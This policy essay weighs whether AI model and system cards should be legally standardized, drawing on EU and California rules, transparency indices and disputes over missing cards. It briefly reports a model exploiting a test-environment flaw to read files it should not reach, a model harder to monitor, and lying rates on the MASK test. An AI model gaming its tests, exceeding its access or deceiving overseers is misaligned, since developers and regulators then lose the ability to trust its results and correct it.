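# Should AI model and system cards follow a standardized, legally mandated format?

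## What model cards and system cards are, and what a mandate could fix

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model, stating what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. A system card is a longer document about an AI system as people use it, covering the system's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards around the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, four of the companies that build the most capable models, all publish model cards or system cards. Until recently no law required them to, and each company still largely decides what to include.

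A common format would help the customers, researchers and officials who rely on these documents compare one company's figures with another's. It is harder to decide whether the law should require one, because the documents cover hazards that hardly anyone measured a few years ago, the companies run most of the tests themselves, and some of the contents are commercially valuable or dangerous in the wrong hands. Supporters of a mandate expect developers to leave out the most important information if they can choose what to report. Opponents expect a legally required format to lag behind the technology and reduce a useful document to a formality.

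### The original proposal

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They wanted every released machine-learning model to come with a record of one to two pages, because serious errors were coming to light only after release, through the people they harmed. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Other industries already had reporting conventions. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender. The FDA requirement is a legal mandate about the contents of a report, but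 Mitchell and colleagues did not call for a law requiring model cards.

The proposed card has nine sections:

- model details, such as developer, date, version and licence
- intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
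- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses are the central part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide poor results for one of them. They illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people as factory workers, but missed that the secretaries were all white and the factory workers all men.

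Two worked examples show what such a breakdown reveals. The first card describes a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its four overall error rates all fall between 0.04 and 0.14, but the results differ by age and gender. When the classifier labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. The card records that the dataset has no labels for race or skin type, so nobody could test for the errors that Buolamwini had found. The second card covers two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The early version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated the different identity terms more evenly.

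These two cards use the same headings but different metrics. The smile detector's card reports error rates, while the toxicity classifier's card reports a score for how well the model separates toxic from harmless comments about a given group. That is reasonable because the tasks differ, but it means that common headings only help readers find the fairness results. For readers to compare the numbers, developers would also have to agree on the tests.

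Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless wanted comparison for ethical reasons, so that people choosing between models would weigh fairness and inclusion alongside accuracy. They also hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. But they let developers tailor the sections, give only basic facts about proprietary training data and keep their training techniques private. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought it unlikely in the near term that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading claims. They recommended outside audits as a complement. Supporters and opponents of a mandated format can therefore both find support in the founding paper.

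Later work moved towards fixed fields. In 2020, Google released a toolkit with a standard template and a machine-readable definition of each field (Google Research, *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*). *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapted model and data cards to European regulation, with the aim of certification.

### From model cards to system cards

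Unlike a smile detector, which has one job, a large language model is used for thousands, and the harm it can do depends heavily on the tools it can operate, the filters around it and who has access. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which needs a car to go anywhere. It credits Meta with formalizing the system card on the reasoning that risk arises in the whole chain from data to model to product, so a document about the model alone misses much of it.

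Two recent Anthropic releases, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, illustrate the difference. They have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields and is available to vetted users. The same description of the weights would fit both, but they would need separate accounts of what users can get them to do.

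In practice the two names overlap. Google calls its documents model cards, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose, and one commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls Anthropic's system card a "200+ page model card". A statute therefore has to define the document by its contents rather than by its title.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, dated September 1, reports tests in seven areas:

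- catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling them
- cybersecurity
- responses to harmful requests
- safety when the model acts as an agent
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends
- model welfare, meaning the model's apparent preferences and distress
- general capabilities

The alignment chapter runs to nearly 50 pages and the capabilities chapter to about 40, while the description of training data and process takes up less than a page and the main test of social bias about three. These proportions are roughly the reverse of the 2019 card's. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, with some outside testing, and the central findings are judgements as much as measurements. For example, Anthropic concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known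 chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, arranges much of the same material differently. It opens with a seven-point safety overview, which begins with the finding that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI gives a separate chapter to monitorability, meaning how well overseers can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, while Anthropic puts related tests in its alignment chapter. The formal assessment of catastrophic risks starts on page 71, but in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published less than eleven weeks later, it comes near the front. None of this is improper, but anyone comparing cards, even from one company,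 has to find the matching passages first.

### Three separate choices

A "standardized, legally mandated format" involves three decisions that lawmakers can make separately. The first is whether to require a document at all. The second is whether and how strictly to fix its contents. From loosest to strictest, the law could list topics, define each field, or prescribe the tests behind the numbers. The third is whether the document will be available to the public, to downstream providers that build the developer's model into their own products, or only to a regulator.

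The European Union and California already have laws that apply to AI documentation, alongside developers' voluntary practice. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and signatories record facts about each model in a Model Documentation Form. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report.

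| | Document required by law? | Contents fixed? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cards | No | No, the developer chooses | The public |
| EU Model Documentation Form | The AI Act requires documentation; the form is one way to supply it | Yes, field by field | The AI Office (the EU supervisor) and downstream providers |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for frontier models | Topics only, no set format | The public |

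The rows overlap in practice. Anthropic states in its September card that it has a single compliance framework for both SB 53 and the Code of Practice, so a card that began as a voluntary disclosure is now part of a legal regime. No row combines a legal duty, fixed fields and public readers. The full mandate that supporters describe would go further than either law.

### The case for fixing the contents

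The best argument for requiring a standard format by law, rather than just encouraging one, is that no developer can make its card comparable with others on its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues call for a consistent minimum set of fields and warn that varying structures will confuse organizations trying to compare products against their own needs. But a standard set of fields may not be enough. OpenAI cautions that scores from its own earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because policies, datasets and grading methods have changed. If one company's results are not comparable over time, shared headings will not make results comparable across companies. A mandate meant to achieve that would probably have to prescribe at least some tests, which is a much bigger undertaking than designing a form.

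A second argument for a mandate is that when developers choose what a card contains, a reader usually cannot tell whether a missing test went badly or was never run. A developer that discloses a bad result can therefore look worse than one that never tested. Anthropic disclosed in its September card that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. A competitor that did no such testing would have had nothing embarrassing to publish. If the format had a fixed field for this testing, the competitor would have to report a result or leave a visible blank.

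The available evidence suggests that customers often do not treat gaps in a model's documentation as a reason to choose another. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can download, and found practically no relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation on safety and governance. The study measured depth by counting keywords, which is crude, and companies paying for closed models may look harder. Still, if users were avoiding poorly documented models, the study should have found some sign of it.

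Fixed fields can also make claims easier to check. A statement that risk is "low" is hard for an outsider to test, but a third-party evaluator can repeat a defined test with a stated threshold and disagree with the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, agreed with the company that the new model had not crossed its next biological risk threshold, but complained that nobody outside could tell what score would have crossed it. A form could require the developer to name that score in advance, but could not ensure that the score was a good one. If no one has the access or authority to verify a field, readers must still rely on the developer's honesty, as Mitchell and colleagues said of the voluntary card.

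### The case against

If a legislature had written the nine model card sections proposed in 2019 into law, developers would have to publish careful results by demographic group, but the form would have no specific field for whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. That is now the first thing OpenAI tells its readers. The hazards readers most need to hear about tend to be new, so an older form will tend to lack a place for them. Individual tests become outdated even faster. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) because recent models score close to the maximum. Anthropic classed one of its manipulation tests as inconclusive, partly for the same reason. A law that required those scores would make developers report figures that no longer distinguish one model from another. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by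 setting a minimum that developers are free to add to, or by letting an agency revise the fields, though how well that works depends on how fast the agency acts.

Developers may also focus on the required fields, have lawyers vet each entry, and leave out findings that no field covers. OpenAI volunteered in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but a company could fully comply with a fixed form without disclosing anything similar. Required headings do not guarantee substance either. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models draft cards from papers and code repositories. The drafts agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, mostly because the source documents contained so little about them. A rule can require an entry in that field, but the entry will be filler unless someone has done the underlying work.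 However, boilerplate also appears without a legally required form. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training summary of Anthropic's November card from earlier versions.

The burden of documentation is a real objection for small and open developers, but a weak one for the largest companies, which already write 200 pages. Hugging Face and similar platforms host more than two million models and datasets, and Zhang and colleagues observe that many of their creators lack the capacity to maintain rigorous documentation. Automatic drafting might help, although they found a trade-off in their tests between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the source. Open developers may be unable to complete some fields at all, because they often build on someone else's model or on text that another model generated, and Chae and colleagues found that the original developers rarely disclose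 these influences in a standard way.

The usual answer to the objection about cost is a size threshold. In the EU, the main duties to disclose safety risks apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and in California the threshold is 10^26. These thresholds exempt nearly all developers, but they give up part of the mandate's benefit because they also exclude most of the open models whose thin documentation worried Chae and colleagues.

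The last objection is that disclosure can do harm. Details of training data and methods are trade secrets, and a precise account of where a model helps with a biological weapon, or of a bypass that still defeats its safeguards, would help people who want to misuse the model. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for proprietary information from the start. The objection applies mainly to public disclosure, since a developer can give a regulator the sensitive fields in confidence and publish the rest. But customers and independent researchers then can't compare or challenge the withheld information, and the public has to trust that the regulator has the staff and expertise to read the forms.

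## Voluntary cards: are they comparable, and do they appear on time?

Developers could have agreed, without any law, to use a common format for their cards and to publish each card the day its model comes out. How far they got is the best evidence on whether they need a law.

### What the reports leave out

The most careful comparison covers only tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The checklist includes, for example, how many questions a test contained, how the developer prompted the model, how human experts scored and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer could do well by fully describing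 a poor test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the developer tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

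Individual reports did much worse than the combined figure of 16 suggests. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google at most five of 19 that applied. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test but eight of 22 for another. Each company reported something that the others left out. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Google gave confidence intervals for its score but no human scores to compare it with, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

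The missing human scores mattered. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which told readers that the new one was better. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. (For the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.)

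OpenAI's virology result shows how a report can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on a version in which the model must identify every correct answer.

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
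| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

On the first version of the test, o3 seems to be no better at virology than o1, but on the second it scores about a quarter higher. This is most likely because both models had reached the maximum score they could get on the easier version, although the two versions also used slightly different questions. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But the report didn't warn readers that the format could mask an improvement, although it clearly explained OpenAI's changes for a different biology test.

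Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the companies wrote them before the checklist existed. Reed and colleagues also helped write the checklist they applied, though they sent their scores to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

A much larger study suggests that the problem isn't confined to biology. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. They checked whether the results came with the basic settings an outsider would need to rerun each test, such as the maximum answer length and the setting that controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Developers and outside evaluators had both reported results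 for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom check a developer's figure against anyone else's. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements may be noise, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation. The collection includes leaderboards as well as developers' own documents, so it measures public reporting in general rather than system cards specifically.

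Publishing full settings would not always make a result reproducible. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or configurations that customers can't use. It found similar practices across the industry. In its assessment, Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared and whether test questions had leaked into training data.

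### The ranking depends on the checklist

Two studies published in the same month scored whole companies on transparency and reached very different results for xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 14 points out of 100, tying it for last among 13 companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave it about 80%, placing it in the leading group with Anthropic and Microsoft.

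Part of the gap reflects a real change at xAI. The Index scored Grok 3, which xAI released without publishing any safety tests. The Atlas looked at Grok 4.1, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of that model's abuse potential, "concerning propensities" and dangerous capabilities.

The two projects also measure different things. The Index covers a model from its inputs to its effects on society. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern inputs such as training data, computing power, energy and cost, and only ten concern the model's risks and the safeguards trained into it. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, and 5% to hardware, software and energy use combined. A company that publishes safety tests but keeps its training data secret will do far better on the Atlas than on the Index.

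The scoring differed too. For the Index, two researchers marked every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores. Some indicators are demanding; for example, a company earns the point for a reproducible risk evaluation only if it releases the code and prompts. For the Atlas, three language models read material from web searches, labelled each topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and decided by majority vote. This method cost under $3 for 50 models, but it mostly rewards a company for writing about a topic at length. The Index is the better guide to what outsiders can check, while the Atlas is more useful for seeing whether a document covers the expected safety topics.

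The Index's most quoted finding, that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, also needs careful reading. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point for stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without them the average would have been about 49.

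Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the Index team approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and Anthropic was among those that stopped. But the two averages are not enough to determine how much less open the industry became.

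Section headings are inconsistent too. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they examined, which included 100 cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

### Late and missing cards

In July 2023, Google and several other companies pledged at the White House to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In May 2024, a larger group that included xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risks. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

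Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found no card by April 9. A week earlier, Google had told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it did not say whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model. Critics such as Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology considered this a broken promise. The White House pledge supports their view, because Google itself advertised the model as better than the state of the art. The Seoul text offers weaker support, since a company that publishes late can still claim to be transparent.

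The full report that Reed and colleagues audited came out on June 27, about three months after the launch. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google had by then said it planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that policy, people can use a preview for months before the detailed report appears.

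When cards are voluntary, a developer can also decide that a model doesn't need one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and told customers that it beat some existing models at programming, according to a news summary on AllSides (2025). OpenAI did not publish a card for it. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model would not get one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model." That may have been a fair description, since OpenAI had more capable models. But OpenAI benefited from its own decision about what counted as frontier, and outsiders had little basis for disagreeing without test results.

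xAI's omission was the plainest. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 as its most advanced model, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted on July 10 that it had no card. Researchers at two rival companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out, in remarks reported in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek published cards. Both work for competitors, and Barak's own employer had skipped a card three months earlier, but the facts were not in dispute. xAI did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

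The surviving version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" August 20, about six weeks after the model's release, though an earlier version may have appeared somewhat sooner.

Google's February 12, 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning, raised the question of whether an update needs new documentation. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the account of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that asked Google about this. By that account, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests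 had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public had access to an undocumented frontier model for a week. The timing makes that plausible, but the jump in scores doesn't prove it, because extra reasoning time can raise scores substantially without changing the underlying model.

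OpenAI's "Pro" models show the same gap. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's March 2026 card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which was probably better at biological research. After readers responded, they added a correction saying that Pro versions since o3-pro had lacked separate cards and were probably the same model with more computing power per question. OpenAI had given that reason for not publishing a separate card for o3-pro, and had argued in its GPT-5 card that the ordinary version's results were "strong proxies" for Pro's. But it also ran the GPT-5 biology tests on Pro, because extra computing can raise scores and the model was close to a risk threshold. OpenAI therefore accepted that the difference can matter, and it decides for itself when it does.

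### Where practice stands now

By late 2026 all four companies publish cards for their main models. The newest cards are no longer purely voluntary, because California law has required a report on new frontier models since January. Anthropic has gone beyond what it promised. In April 2026 it published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts.

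xAI has changed the most, though not steadily. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, the company set out to assess the model's safety, with sections on malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. A few months later, in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it described the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on August 12, and five days later xAI corrected several results in it, including those on self-harm and on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. xAI deserves credit for logging the corrections. But MASK is not a minor figure: under the rules xAI published in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on that test. A week after publishing those rules, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not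 apply to a model designed for coding.

That episode supports publication, since outsiders could compare the score with the rule only because they had both. It also fits a shift in critics' complaints. In 2025 they mostly complained that cards had not been published. More recent disputes concern variants or contents missing from a card, as in the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's latest models, reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

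### What a duty to publish would fix

A simple legal duty to publish a report on release would have addressed the reporting problems with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were flagship models, and in each case a company representative or adviser said that the tests had already been done. The law would have to define release as the first day the public can use a model, or a company could delay its report by calling the model a preview.

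The same duty would cover GPT-4.1, Deep Think and the Pro models only if lawmakers drafted its scope carefully. With a legal definition of a frontier model, developers would no longer decide which models count, though the definition might still exempt a model like GPT-4.1. For Deep Think, the law would need to specify how large an update requires a new report. For the Pro models, it would have to cover the strongest configuration customers can use, not just the underlying model.

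A duty of this kind would not have filled the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, because all three companies had published. Fixed fields can solve the problem of missing human scores, test settings and thresholds. They could reasonably start with the eight criteria that at least one report met in full, then add the eight that reports met only in part. The seven that no report met are harder, because developers may be withholding example questions and prompting methods for security or commercial reasons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that in such cases an independent body should see the details and vouch for them in the report.

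Fixed fields, however, would not have made the virology scores comparable, because OpenAI had already stated the answer format, which is all a field would have required. The law would have had to name the version of the test, and such details quickly go out of date. The Index team, for example, replaced more than half of its own indicators after two years. A requirement to explain any departure from a test's published method, and how it could affect the score, would probably last longer than a list of approved tests.

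## The EU's Model Documentation Form: fixed fields, limited readership

Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to document new general-purpose models they bring to the EU market. Annex XI lists what the documentation for authorities must cover, and Annex XII does the same for downstream providers. The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice turns these lists into the fields of the Model Documentation Form.

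The duty also covers smaller developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

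Documenting a model is mandatory, although signing the Code is voluntary. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories must document everything the form lists, but they can use their own layout instead of the form. They must have the documentation ready when the model goes on the market, keep it up to date, and store old versions for ten years. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of legal compliance.

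### Who receives each field

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* first covers the model's name, version, release dates, architecture, size, licence and intended uses. The rest covers how the developer trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Many fields have a recommended length, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process. These lengths total about 3,000 words, so a completed form would be far shorter than a 200-page system card.

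The form has no field for test results, so a developer can complete it without giving any benchmark scores or mentioning whether the model could help make a weapon. The field closest to fairness testing covers how the developer looked for bias in the training data. Anthropic's September card, by contrast, consists mostly of tests, and neither document could replace the other.

Each field also has tick-boxes showing who may receive it:

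| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

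For example, a company building a legal research tool on another developer's model would learn from the form that the model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, but only the AI Office could learn that it has 240 billion. The company would not learn how much computing power was used to train the model. It would learn whether the training data included web pages or users' conversations, but not how the developer chose that data.

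Downstream providers should receive the fields meant for them without having to ask. They can also request any other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer. A customer could obtain test results this way, subject to trade secret protection, but answers about different models might not be comparable.

The authorities receive the fields meant for them only on request. National authorities must go through the AI Office, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office therefore doesn't automatically collect completed forms, though it can ask many developers for the same field if it has a reason to. This protects trade secrets but sacrifices some of the comparability that is supposed to justify a fixed format.

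The public, including independent researchers who aren't building a product, has no right to see the form. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it. The AI Act does require a separate public summary of the training data, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none.

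### The separate report on systemic risk

The tests missing from the form go in a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen (2026) put the threshold at 10^25 computing operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

Unlike the form, the Model Report is something developers must send to the AI Office without being asked. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that it is due before the developer places the model on the market. The Code lets a developer acting in good faith send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

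The Model Report must explain how the developer identified and analysed the risks, what it did to reduce them and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code also requires several of the details that Reed and colleagues could not find in public reports on biological and chemical risks. Developers must describe how they got the best performance from the model, compare its scores with human scores where possible, and supply sample inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

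Developers must also describe how they intend the model to behave. The Code, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), calls for the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The institute observed that Anthropic's public card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention Constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model on written principles. Anthropic has published those principles elsewhere, but someone who read only the card would have missed them.

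CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". But the Model Report must cover set topics without following a fixed form, and developers still choose most of the tests. The EU has in effect fixed the fields where the kinds of facts to report change slowly, such as a model's size and data sources, and left more freedom where tests quickly become outdated. This sensibly answers the objection that a legal format will lag behind the technology, but it leaves the most important results the hardest to compare.

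The public may see little of the Model Report. Signatories must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. For the leading models, people outside the AI Office will mostly continue to rely on the system card. Only the AI Office can check whether a card leaves out something the developer disclosed to it in confidence.

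### Who signed and who is exempt

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. This objection is weak against the form, because Annex XI of the Act already requires providers to document the training process, data, computing power and energy use. It is stronger against the safety chapter, which turns a few short legal duties into a detailed procedure.

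xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the AI Act and the Code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore has no commitment to the Model Documentation Form, although it still owes the documentation that Article 53 requires. The choice fits its public record, since it now publishes safety tests but has disclosed little about its training data.

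The Commission tells reluctant companies that signing reduces paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", in remarks quoted by ASIS International. But under the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, a company that doesn't sign should explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A policy brief from the research organization GovAI, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, therefore predicts that the Code will become the benchmark for companies that rejected it.

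Developers do not have to supply the form's information if they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and basic facts about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, on the reasoning that an open licence does not reduce that risk.

The exemption largely resolves the complaint about burden for small teams. A developer who modifies someone else's model enough to become responsible for it has to document only the modification. The form also allows some gaps. For example, a developer can enter "N/A" for energy use if its computing supplier won't provide the figures, as long as it states what information is missing.

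But the exemption also removes useful information. The form has a field for the models a new one is based on, which is close to what Chae and colleagues found missing from open models. Most of the developers they studied would probably not have to fill it in. A narrower exemption could still require that field and waive the rest, since naming a parent model takes almost no effort.

### Who decides what the fields are

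The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani as heads of the group that wrote the Transparency chapter. Bommasani had helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index and score companies on disclosure before he helped design what they disclose to the EU. The group added the form in March 2025, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final version appeared four months later.

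Formal standards bodies work more slowly. CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards, have concentrated on what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those standards ran late, which is partly why the EU postponed the rules they support. The rules will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If CEN and CENELEC write a standard for general-purpose models and the Commission approves it, companies that follow it will get a legal presumption of compliance, which is more than the Code offers.

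International standards could also fill in parts of the Code, which lets signatories rely on them where they cover the same ground. ISO, the main international standards body, has developed a common vocabulary for describing AI systems. In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, began outlining a standard for documenting datasets and models, which it planned to pass to private standards bodies. Such a standard would suit companies that sell the same model worldwide, but it would be binding only if a law or contract referred to it.

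Experts chosen by a regulator can write a form in months. AI changes so quickly that I expect speed to matter more than the wider consensus standards bodies seek.

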